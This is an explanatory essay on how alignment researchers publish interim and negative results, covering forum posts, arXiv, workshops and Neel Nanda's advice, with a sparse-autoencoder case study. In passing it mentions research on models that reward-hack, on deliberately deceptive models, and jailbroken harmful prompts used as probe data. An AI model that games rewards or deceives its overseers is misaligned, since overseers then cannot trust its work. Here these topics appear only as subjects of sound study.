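# Sharing interim and negative alignment results early through forum posts and workshop papers

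## Where an alignment result can be published, and how long each route takes

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. The field developed partly outside universities, and its researchers still publish both on web forums and at machine-learning conferences. A forum post can go up the day its author finishes it, while a conference paper takes months to appear. A researcher with an unfinished or disappointing result has to decide which route to use and how soon to publish.

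An interim result is one that researchers report before the work is done. Suppose a team trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. After three weeks the probe works on one model and one set of questions, and the team publishes that result before testing the probe more widely. A negative result is a finding that something did not work. For example, the same team might test the probe on a new kind of lie and find that it does no better than chance. That finding could save another group from a wasted project, but only if the group hears of it before starting, so the speed of each outlet matters.

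Neel Nanda researches mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings, and has led Google DeepMind's team on the subject. He also writes long guides for newcomers on how to do this research and write it up. He runs one of the streams of MATS, a full-time training programme of several months that pairs people entering alignment research with an experienced mentor. Participants typically write a paper, with weekly check-ins.

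### Forum posts

Alignment researchers mostly post on LessWrong, a general discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site that the LessWrong team built for technical work. Posts go up without peer review. Readers check them afterwards by voting and commenting, and the author can correct the text the same day.

The Alignment Forum filters its authors, but a post there is not a formal publication. Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta* (2018) presented the forum as a semi-private site with limited membership, whose discussions other LessWrong readers could follow. A post there gives some evidence of the author's standing in the field, but very little about whether the result is right. To judge that, a reader has to read the comments and see who wrote them.

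The AI Alignment Forum opened officially on 29 October 2018. One of its core goals was to make it easier for new people to start on technical alignment research (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* quotes the site's builders as saying that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They thought an online forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review", and so a better chance of helping the field settle on good standards.

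Forum feedback is plainly faster than journal review, but not clearly more comprehensive in every case. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written when the site was almost three years old, reports that several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. That is four or five comments per post, presumably including authors' replies and remarks that don't assess the work. A post that interests many researchers can get far more scrutiny than any journal would arrange, while a dull but useful negative result may get none.

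### arXiv preprints

arXiv is a free public server for preprints, papers that authors release before peer review or without it. Volunteer moderators, who hold advanced degrees in their subjects, check that a submission looks like a scholarly paper, contains original research and fits its subject category. They do not referee it and they give authors no feedback. A reader can infer that the paper passed for research in its field, and not much beyond that.

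arXiv's moderators can decline research proposals and course projects, so they may reject an interim note that mostly describes planned work. Arguments without experiments are harder to post. The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer-science section now requires review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, while ordinary research papers are unaffected. A preprint is not a formal publication, but it stays on the record even if the author adds a corrected version.

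Newcomers to arXiv need an endorsement. Until January 2026, an email address at a university or research institution was generally enough for a first submission. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that since 21 January, first-time posters must be endorsed by an established arXiv author in their own field, a rule meant to counter a rise in fraudulent submissions. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. The endorser should know the author or look at the paper, but need not read it closely or verify the work, so an endorsement is not evidence that the paper is correct. Someone in a programme like MATS would naturally ask their mentor, but an independent researcher without contacts may have to write to a stranger.

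Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also capped new submissions at two per person per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a mathematicians' social network, the cap applies across all subject categories and includes rejected submissions, but not papers submitted by a co-author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns at submitting.

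Few alignment researchers finish three papers in a month, so the cap hardly matters for ordinary papers. It does restrict anyone who wants to post each fortnight's findings as a separate preprint, and it discourages submitting borderline notes. A team can still report a project in stages under a single entry, because arXiv treats new versions as replacements and limits them to one a week only after the fifth version.

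### Workshop papers

A machine learning workshop is usually a one-day meeting on a single topic, attached to a large conference such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the field's three main general conferences. Workshop organisers recruit their own reviewers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, asks organisers to find enough reviewers for every paper to get three reviews, with nobody reading more than three papers. It describes workshops as an informal venue for work in progress.

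Acceptance at a workshop means that a few people who know the topic read the paper and thought it worth discussing. The bar is well below the main conference's, and authors may get no chance to answer their reviewers. The Actionable Interpretability workshop, for example, used double-blind review but had no rebuttal phase.

Most of these workshops are non-archival, meaning that they do not publish papers in formal proceedings, so authors can later submit the same work to a conference or journal. Workshops may still post these papers on their websites. All NeurIPS workshops are non-archival, but workshops elsewhere may not be. The call for ACL's *BlackboxNLP 2025*, a long-running interpretability workshop, offered archival papers for completed research and non-archival abstracts for work in progress. An archival paper generally cannot be submitted to a conference later, so it is worth checking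 a workshop's policy before submitting.

Several workshop organisers have explicitly invited unfinished or negative work. The forum announcement *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* listed negative results among the submissions it welcomed. ACL's *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals* had a "Flash Track" for papers of up to four pages on early ideas and preliminary results. For 2026, BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* added a track for papers of up to six pages that try to reproduce established interpretability results, which seems well suited to failed replications.

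### Conference papers

In machine learning, conference papers play the role that journal articles play in most sciences. Besides NeurIPS, the main general venues are ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Reviewers who cannot see the authors' names write reports, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer, the area chair, weighs the exchange before the conference decides. Acceptance counts as formal publication and means that several reviewers and an area chair found the work new and sound enough to publish, though people dispute how reliable their judgments are.

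Interim results are a poor fit for ICLR. In its 2027 call for papers, ICLR warns first-time authors that a typical paper takes significantly more work than a course project, and it advises anyone who isn't completely certain that everything in their paper is correct to keep working. This warning carries some weight because ICLR keeps every submission public under its authors' names, even if it is rejected or withdrawn. ICLR's author guidelines also allow each person to be an author on only one paper where no author has previously published at a major venue.

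### One result, four dates

The timelines below assume a result that is written up and ready on Friday 1 May 2026. The workshop dates come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's notice, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). The conference dates come from the NeurIPS calendar, and *Call For Papers 2026*, also from NeurIPS, confirms them.

| Route | Deadline | Decision | First public reader | Wait from 1 May |
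|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | none | none | 1 May | same day |
| arXiv preprint | none | moderators, usually within days | about 5 May | under a week |
| Workshop at ICML 2026 | 8 May | 12 June | between 12 June and 10 July | 6 to 10 weeks |
| NeurIPS 2026 main conference | 6 May | 24 September | between 24 September and 8 December | 21 to 32 weeks |

The arXiv date is an estimate that assumes the author already has an endorsement and moderators do not hold the paper back. For the workshop and the conference, the earlier date is the decision, before which the paper has no public standing, and the later date is the first day an audience could hear about it in person. The table also understates how long the slow routes take, because it assumes that a full paper exists on 1 May. A forum post can be a few plots and a page of explanation, so in practice its lead is longer by the weeks it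 takes to write the paper.

Because workshops and conferences have fixed deadlines, finishing a result slightly later can delay a decision by months. If the same result had been ready eight days later, on 9 May, it would have missed both deadlines. The next round of NeurIPS workshops had a suggested submission deadline of 29 August and had to issue decisions by 29 September. The next of the three big conferences was ICLR 2027, which, according to its call for papers, closed on 25 September and decides on 16 December. The eight-day delay would push the workshop decision back by 109 days, the conference decision by 83, and a forum post by eight. The wait could be shorter for work that suited BlackboxNLP, which took direct submissions until 17 July. ICLR also opens reviews to the public, so outsiders could follow an anonymous submission from 5 November, before the decision.

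In July 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) called for short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to nine for its NeurIPS meeting, due by 22 August. NeurIPS required workshops to decide by 22 September, and the workshop later set its meeting for 7 December (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). A four-page paper submitted on the deadline could therefore wait a month for a decision and 107 days to be presented. The next big conference where the same researchers could submit, ICLR 2026, accepted papers until 24 September and scheduled its decisions for 25 January 2026, five months after the workshop deadline (ICLR, *Call for Papers*).

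For someone who has a result in early December 2026, the workshop round to consider is ICLR's next one. ICLR suggests 1 February 2027 as the submission deadline and requires organisers to put accepted papers online by 26 February, which is still almost twelve weeks away.

These waits apply to an author who uses only one route, but the rules allow authors to combine them. ICLR's guidelines allow submissions that have already appeared on websites without peer review, or at workshops without proceedings. The ICML workshop said it welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) had done the summer before. So the author with a result on 1 May could have posted it on the forum that afternoon, put a preprint on arXiv the following week, and sent the paper to NeurIPS on the 6th and to the workshop on the 8th. This sequence would not have been possible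 with an archival workshop. Because review is anonymous, the submitted paper must not identify the earlier version as the authors' own.

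## Nanda's advice on what to write up, when and where

Nanda gave most of his advice on publishing in three long forum posts in 2025. *How I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into stages, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* guides newcomers through their first months, and *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* covers the writing. Together they describe a series of decisions, starting with whether to publish at all.

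Nanda's basic reason for publishing is that research nobody reads makes no difference. He also tells newcomers that public work is their best credential, because a mentor or employer can judge from it whether they can do research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called a paper "a portable credential", meaning that it counts wherever its author wrote it.

Nanda thinks it backfires when a newcomer who needs a credential exaggerates a weak result. He considers a negative or inconclusive result with good analysis much better than a positive one with poor support, and he thinks less of people who pretend their results are better than they are.

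This invented example applies the advice to a disappointing result. Mira wants to detect when a chatbot is bluffing, or answering confidently without knowing the answer. The simple approach is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity at one layer, or processing step. Mira's new method tracks how the activity changes across all the layers, and she expects it to do better.

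### Practice projects and sprints

Nanda suggests that newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. The projects are meant for practising skills with fast feedback, such as writing and debugging experiments. Newcomers don't need to publish any of them, though it's a bonus if they find something cool and want to write it up. He also wants them to spend at least an hour afterwards reviewing what worked and what they would change.

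Mira spends four days rebuilding a published probe on a newer model, makes private notes on her mistakes and moves on. Other researchers lose little by this, since they would learn almost nothing from a beginner's unchecked four-day result.

After that, Nanda recommends sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, the researcher switches to something else by default and continues only if the project looks truly promising. Nanda expects many projects to fail at this stage and doesn't want people to get stuck on their first ambitious idea.

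Mira's sprint runs from 7 to 18 December 2026. She tests both methods on 1,000 questions, and the chatbot is bluffing on half of them. Her method classifies 81% correctly and the linear probe 86%. She has no good idea for closing the gap, so by Nanda's rule she should drop her method.

Mira still has to decide whether to publish, and Nanda's advice on this is a bit unclear. He tells people at this stage to prioritise good public write-ups of sprints that went well. Given what he says about negative results, he probably means sprints that taught the researcher something worth passing on. Mira's sprint may qualify, depending on how sure she can be of what she learned. Someone who took "went well" to mean "the method worked" would switch projects after every failure and publish only the successes.

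### Checking that there is a result

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda suggests that researchers list everything they have learned and, ideally, show the list to someone else. For each item, they should then ask how comfortable they would be defending the claim that they have "meaningful, positive evidence" for it, and why anyone else might care. A negative result can pass this test, but it needs positive evidence that the method does worse, not just a lack of evidence that it works.

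Mira's list has three items:

- Her method loses to the linear probe on her test.
- It takes six times as long to train.
- Changes between layers carry no extra information about bluffing.

She would defend the first two. The third is her guess at why the method lost, and she has run no experiment that could distinguish it from other explanations, so she keeps it out of her claims.

Nanda wants researchers to check that their evidence is correct before writing, because he thinks many published papers are basically false or wildly misleading. He advises them to re-implement the critical experiments in a different way if they can. Ideally, they would verify every experiment worth mentioning, and at least 75% of them. He also recommends rewriting key experiments by hand if a language model wrote most of the code.

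Mira has eight experiments worth mentioning, so she has to re-check at least six. She starts with the main comparison. A rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.003, which means that if the methods were equally good, a gap of five points or more would occur about three times in a thousand.

Nanda is sceptical of exploratory results unless the p-value is below 0.001, because someone who is exploring can try a huge number of hypotheses, and some will look good by luck. Mira therefore runs both methods on 2,000 fresh questions. This time her method scores 82% and the probe 87%, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001. On a second chatbot the probe leads by only one point, which could easily be noise. She can now make the narrow claim that the new method did worse than a linear probe on one model and showed no advantage on another.

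A sceptic might still suspect that Mira did the work badly. Nanda writes that projects can fail through incompetence or bad luck, so it is hard to conclude much from a failure without evidence that the researcher is competent. This is a serious difficulty for newcomers, who have the least such evidence.

Mira can put some of it in the write-up. Nanda warns researchers against tuning their own method carefully while neglecting the baseline, the simpler method they compare it with. With a negative result, the risk is neglecting the new method instead, so she should show that she tuned it at least as carefully as the baseline probe. She can also add an artificial signal to the data that shows up only as a change between layers. If her code finds it, a basic bug is a much less likely explanation for the failure.

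A more experienced researcher might still have found a version that works, so Mira should say that this version lost and leave open whether the general idea could succeed.

### A forum post or a preprint

Nanda says a blog post, on LessWrong or a personal site, is the simplest and least formal way to publish, and a fine place to start. He considers an arXiv preprint much more legible, presumably because people outside the forums recognise it as research and know how to cite it. He thinks people generally overestimate the standard required for preprints and workshop papers.

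He also writes in *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* that a preprint is "not much extra effort" for someone who already has a high-quality blog post. This looks too optimistic as a general rule.

In a LessWrong discussion about moving forum posts to arXiv, some alignment researchers compared how long the work had taken. One had helped convert a conceptual post about why people work on agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research. He guessed that the original post had taken no more than 50 hours and the arXiv version perhaps 100 more. The post's author then reported logging 89 hours on the conversion, and guessed that sitting down to write the post had taken less than 20. The first researcher added 20 to 60 hours of his own and revised his estimate for the conversion to closer to 150 hours.

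Much of that time went on extra writing, figures and citations, which the researcher thought were valuable additions. He saw no value in making the style more scholarly or struggling with margins in LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine-learning papers use.

Nanda said in the same discussion that he had trouble with arXiv too. He had written a post on grokking, where a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. He submitted the post as a PDF, and arXiv's moderators rejected it as a blog post. He had also been paying someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, but the moderators rejected that version too, without explanation. At the time he took this as evidence that putting posts on arXiv isn't easy, though he thought it might still be worth doing. He eventually turned the work into a paper.

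Other people found submitting to arXiv much easier. A researcher with 28 papers there usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit a finished paper.

Nanda's claim is most believable for an experimental post that already has the methods, figures and references of a paper. Formatting should take less time now that language models can do most of it, but the extra writing and checking still take time, and a rough post needs a lot of both. Mira's sprint took about 80 hours, and if her conversion went like the one in the discussion, the preprint would take longer than the research.

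The participants also disagreed about how high arXiv's standards are. One advised against submitting anything that took less than 300 hours, and warned that moderators had told professors they would probably reject work at the level of a student team project. Another had a paper accepted that he now considered poorly researched. Mira therefore can't be sure that arXiv would accept a two-week negative result.

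She should therefore post it on the forum first. Nanda expects readers to remember only a few sentences, so the title and opening summary should state that the new method performed worse than a linear probe. The summary should also mention the second chatbot. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that a key limitation should ideally go in the abstract because many people read nothing else, and a forum post's summary serves the same purpose.

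Below the summary, Mira can show the main comparison, the settings she tried and some randomly chosen questions, so readers can judge the data for themselves. She should also share her code if she can. All of this should take a few days.

### Submitting for a credential

Nanda thinks a first-author paper at a top conference can meaningfully boost a career, especially if it is one of the author's first two. He warns that a conference paper takes a fair bit more work than a preprint or workshop paper, and that newcomers will generally want a collaborator who knows the academic conventions. He adds that peer review matters less in mechanistic interpretability than in most academic fields. He also has little faith in reviewers' consistency, citing a NeurIPS experiment in which separate groups of reviewers judged the same papers.

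Nanda also mentions that one paper can be sent to both a conference and a non-archival workshop. Suppose Mira wants to apply to training programmes and has no papers yet. ICLR's suggested workshop deadline of 1 February falls about six weeks after her sprint ends. Nanda advises switching to writing a month before a conference deadline if possible, which would leave her two weeks for the extra checks, so a short workshop paper is realistic.

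A main-conference paper would be much harder. Nanda counts negative results on promising ideas as novel because they should change what readers believe, but he admits that many reviewers act as though they disagree. Mira would probably need results on several more models and a tested explanation of why her method loses. That is a new project, and she should take it on only if the explanation interests her more than her other ideas do.

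Nanda tells the people he mentors that if they submit to a conference, they should spend most of the project doing the best science they can, and work out how to make it appeal to reviewers only when they write it up. If those changes make the work noticeably worse, they can undo them before uploading it to arXiv.

Nanda's order makes sense because people who think about acceptance from the start may choose questions for how good they look, or collect the kind of evidence reviewers like even when another experiment would answer the question better.

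Mira might weaken her paper by cutting a table of eleven unsuccessful settings to fit the workshop's page limit, but she can restore the table in the arXiv version. Nanda also tells authors to inform their readers and not to overclaim, so she can't hide the loss to the probe from reviewers and add it back later. If she has already posted the full account on the forum, changes made for the workshop do less harm, since readers have had the better version from the start.

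### Keeping the practical knowledge

Nanda dislikes how authors tend to leave their tacit knowledge out of papers because the standard format rewards claims they can defend rigorously. This knowledge might include the steps that finally made an experiment work, a mistake that confused them for months, or a hunch they can't fully defend. He recommends putting it in the first appendix or in an accompanying blog post, where the author can write more freely.

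This material is arguably even more useful when the result is negative, because someone considering a similar method will want to know how Mira's went wrong. Suppose training kept collapsing until she rescaled the activity at each layer. That detail would look minor in a four-page paper, but it could save the next person several days. The third item on her list, her guess that changes between layers add no information, can also go here, as long as she labels it a guess.

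### Posting before the work is finished

Mira's project was over before she published anything. Nanda's most direct statement about sharing partial results is a November 2022 comment on *Conjecture* by Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), an alignment company's review of its first eight months. The company had concluded that it spent too long polishing its work, partly to appeal to funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. It planned to publish faster and encouraged other organisations to share short experiments and unpolished results.

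Nanda agreed emphatically. He wrote that he could probably spend one full day on any of a large number of questions in mechanistic interpretability and find something worth a rough blog post. He wanted many more such posts to exist. He admitted that he had tried to lower his own bar for posting but had mostly procrastinated.

Nanda thought researchers kept partial results private partly because of academic incentives. If another group publishes a finding first, the slower group's work looks less impressive and becomes harder to publish. He thought this seriously harmed open discussion, but he found it hard to blame people for responding to their incentives. He thought organisations outside academia had an advantage because most of their staff aren't aiming for academic careers.

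In 2022 Nanda was enthusiastic about one-day results, but in 2025 he advised that projects of one to five days need no public output. This is probably because he was replying to working researchers in 2022 and advising people who were still learning in 2025. Readers can learn more from a day's work by someone with a track record, because they have less reason to attribute a failure to inexperience.

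Nanda later suggested a standard that works for both groups. A write-up must present its evidence clearly, and the evidence must be strong enough to inform someone's opinion. It doesn't need polish, and its form doesn't really matter. Suppose that halfway through her sprint Mira had tested her method on only 200 questions and found it three points behind. A gap that small on so few questions is well within noise, so a post about it would have told readers nothing. The later result on 2,000 fresh questions meets the standard, even though she still can't explain it.

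People working with Nanda publish at this early stage. On 1 January 2026, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, including Nanda, posted *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* on the Alignment Forum. It is about models that exploit flaws in a task to score well without doing what was intended. They called it a research sprint report from the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream, so readers knew from the start that it came from a short project.

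His DeepMind team has done something similar with a negative result, publishing "Negative Results for SAEs" as a blog post. SAEs are sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Joshua Clymer asked him about the post in a fireside chat on *White-box Methods for AI Control*.

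## A worked case: sparse autoencoders, from interim report to negative result

The research that led to DeepMind's negative result began on the forums in December 2022, a month after Conjecture had decided to publish faster. The researchers posted many of the steps as they went, so readers can see which early claims held up and what consequences the mistakes had.

### What the two methods do

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers would like each number to stand for one concept, but it rarely does. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread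 across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to find those directions without concepts labeled in advance. It learns to rebuild each list of activations using only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. A linear probe, the baseline in Mira's example, does need labels, so researchers train it on examples they have marked as, say, harmful or harmless.

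*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a simple SAE. It turns an activation vector x into coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coefficient, or latent, measures how strongly one direction is present. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Mᵀc, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses α to balance the two terms.

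### The interim report and the papers of 2023

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* appeared in mid-December 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wanted to know whether a network as simple as a sparse autoencoder would find the true feature directions. Because those directions are unknown in a real model, they made artificial activations from 512 known directions in a space of 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. For each true direction they found the closest learned direction, and they averaged the similarities. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

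They also tried the method on a language model with 31 million parameters. The diagnostic plots looked so different from those for the artificial data that they couldn't tell whether they had found the model's real features. They posted anyway so that other people could start using the method and give them early feedback. They left out the code to save time.

The feedback was good. Readers pointed out that two directions per dimension was a very favourable test. One commenter was puzzled that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, and wondered whether the team had divided the penalty by the number of dimensions. The team had divided it by the size of the dictionary, and defended this at the time as practical. In a later review of the post, Sharkey called the choice "pretty silly" and credited Logan Smith, who worked on the Cunningham paper, with identifying the problem. The team could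 have caught it months earlier by taking the comment more seriously.

Others quickly built on the post. In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial-data experiment and released code, which the original team could not easily have done because Conjecture's code was proprietary. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September. They wrote that the interim report had motivated their work, and cited it as evidence that a sparsity penalty can recover true features. Sharkey supervised the project.

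Their directions scored higher on interpretability than those from standard methods, although the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. The reconstructions also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's version raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, and it appeared at the main ICLR conference in 2024 with Huben listed first.

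It is harder to say how much the post influenced Anthropic's paper. Bricken and colleagues published on 4 October 2023, described their method as similar to Sharkey's and mentioned the interim reports as independent work. Someone at Anthropic had already commented under the original post that the company was working on very similar things. Sharkey estimates that the post sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months, a modest claim (the low end is about three days) that nobody can really check.

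The post also suggested that a model of width 256 might hold more than 100,000 features, which would make the method very expensive on large models. It described the evidence as very weak and advised readers to take the plot with a heavy pinch of salt. Sharkey later had the impression that many people read too much into the number anyway, and thought he could have avoided this by leaving it out.

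### Progress Update #1: results below the bar for a paper

By April 2024 DeepMind's interpretability team was working mainly on SAEs. On 19 April it posted Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a set of short write-ups that had not met the team's bar for a paper.

One snippet was about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. The researchers found a single SAE direction for anger that produced angrier text than an existing steering vector did, for the same damage to the model's general performance. But when they tried to steer toward weddings, a vector built from the SAE directions that looked relevant did notably worse than the original steering vector. If they had posted only the anger experiment, readers would have had a much more favorable view of the method.

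Other snippets would have been hard to publish anywhere else. The team replicated Anthropic's "ghost grads", a training trick for reviving dictionary entries that never activate, and found that it did worse than an older technique until they modified it. They also tried to test SAEs on compressed versions of small networks compiled from known programs, but had so many difficulties that they came to doubt the approach. Reporting those difficulties could save another group some weeks of work, though reviewers would not find them exciting.

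Google DeepMind tried to state its confidence in each result and warned that it expected some to be wrong. The team still planned to scale SAEs up to larger models and gave no sign that it would soon change direction. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had been improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations without knowing whether that made them useful.

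### Progress Update #2: the negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported their team's tests of whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They wanted a task that people would care about even without an interest in interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts unlike the training data.

They had reason to expect SAEs to do well. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may fit accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents, perhaps ones for danger or violence, should do that less and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

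The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. For the unfamiliar set, they used other datasets, plus two jailbreaks and two innocent transformations not used in training. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. They ran every example through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and probed layer 20.

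They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | could not fit the training set | below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
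| About 20 SAE latents | almost perfect | distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | about 0.002 below a probe on the raw activations | 0.04 to 0.05 below it |

If the differences in the last row are also measured in AUROC, a probe on the reconstruction misranks roughly one pair of unfamiliar prompts in 20 or 25, while the ordinary linear probe misranks about one in 1,000.

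The researchers worried that they had put SAEs at a disadvantage, because DeepMind had trained its existing SAEs without examples of the model's own chat replies. They tried retraining and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues gave several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. One was that SAEs had helped improve the linear probe that outperformed them. While inspecting the SAE latents, the team noticed one that seemed to detect question marks, and realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences between the datasets before the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on those differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team thought simpler methods could also have found the problem,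 given more time.

They had also become unsure whether even a perfect SAE should do best in this comparison. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, or it may be such a combination that their SAEs had failed to learn. Their experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

The team nevertheless deprioritised basic research on SAEs. It described the probing results as disheartening but not enough to justify the change alone. Other groups had found negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and the few clear successes mostly came from rather contrived tasks. The team kept SAEs as a tool, moved towards topics such as comparing models and studying deliberately deceptive ones, and said it might return to basic SAE research if someone made significant progress on the method's core problems.

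### Was this a test of sparse autoencoders?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. In an exchange on X that he copied into the comments, he argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he saw that as a limitation of interpretability in general. He also thought there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help on this task.

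Nanda replied that this was one of several failures behind the decision, though an emotionally salient one. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had missed the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because they were bad SAEs. He admitted that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

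Marks accepted many of Nanda's reasons but maintained his main point, that when a plain classifier beats an SAE, people should usually lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole. Arthur Conmy, one of the post's authors, mostly agreed and said he had already lowered his. Marks later conceded that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate account of a model did need to revise their views substantially.

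Marks seems right about the probes with few latents, since limiting a probe to 20 concepts could hurt it however good the concepts are. But that limit doesn't explain the last row of the table, where a linear probe on the reconstruction could use everything the SAE preserved and still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. This suggests the SAEs had lost useful information, which is a fault in these SAEs and not in interpretability generally.

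Another commenter suggested trying to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of predicting a human label. A model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, and an SAE could find the model's concept while the probe found the benchmark's. Predicting the model's behavior would therefore be a fairer test of whether SAEs find the concepts that the model uses.

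### What later work found

The best supporting evidence had appeared a month before DeepMind's post. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets. It tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would help a practitioner who uses validation data to choose the best method for each dataset. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. Adding them also gave no consistent gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or unfamiliar prompts. The paper was later published at ICML 2025. It isn't fully independent confirmation, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both studies.

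This project also shows how an early post can be too optimistic. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the paper's results as "substantially more negative" than those posted on the forum a few months earlier. Promising gains had kept disappearing once the researchers built better baselines. For example, combining SAE latents across a whole prompt raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt.

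*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) raised a more basic doubt by comparing normal SAEs with ones that could learn much less about the model, because important parts were fixed at, or held close to, random values during training. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 on probing, against 0.72. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts.

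They also revisited the 2022 interim report's question using a much harder version of its artificial data, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension instead of two. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The designs differ from Conjecture's, so this is not a strict replication, but it suggests that the readers who had called the original test too favourable were right.

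Newer SAE designs haven't clearly improved probing. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduced a variant that beat existing SAEs on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. Some of the checks are now routine. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) compared SAE probes with probes on the full activations and on randomly chosen latents.

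SAEs have been more useful for exploring a model. Nanda considers them pretty good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described them as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. One team there averaged activations over each conversational turn before training an SAE, so that they wouldn't have thousands of separate readings to interpret. An AI judge preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74% against 95%). In 2026 researchers still use SAEs, mostly to generate hypotheses that they then have to test another way.

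### Why other researchers could use the result

DeepMind's result was informative mainly because the team included a linear probe as a baseline. Without it, they could have reported that 20 interpretable latents detected harmful prompts almost perfectly, and the experiment would have looked like a success. This is why Nanda warned about neglected baselines.

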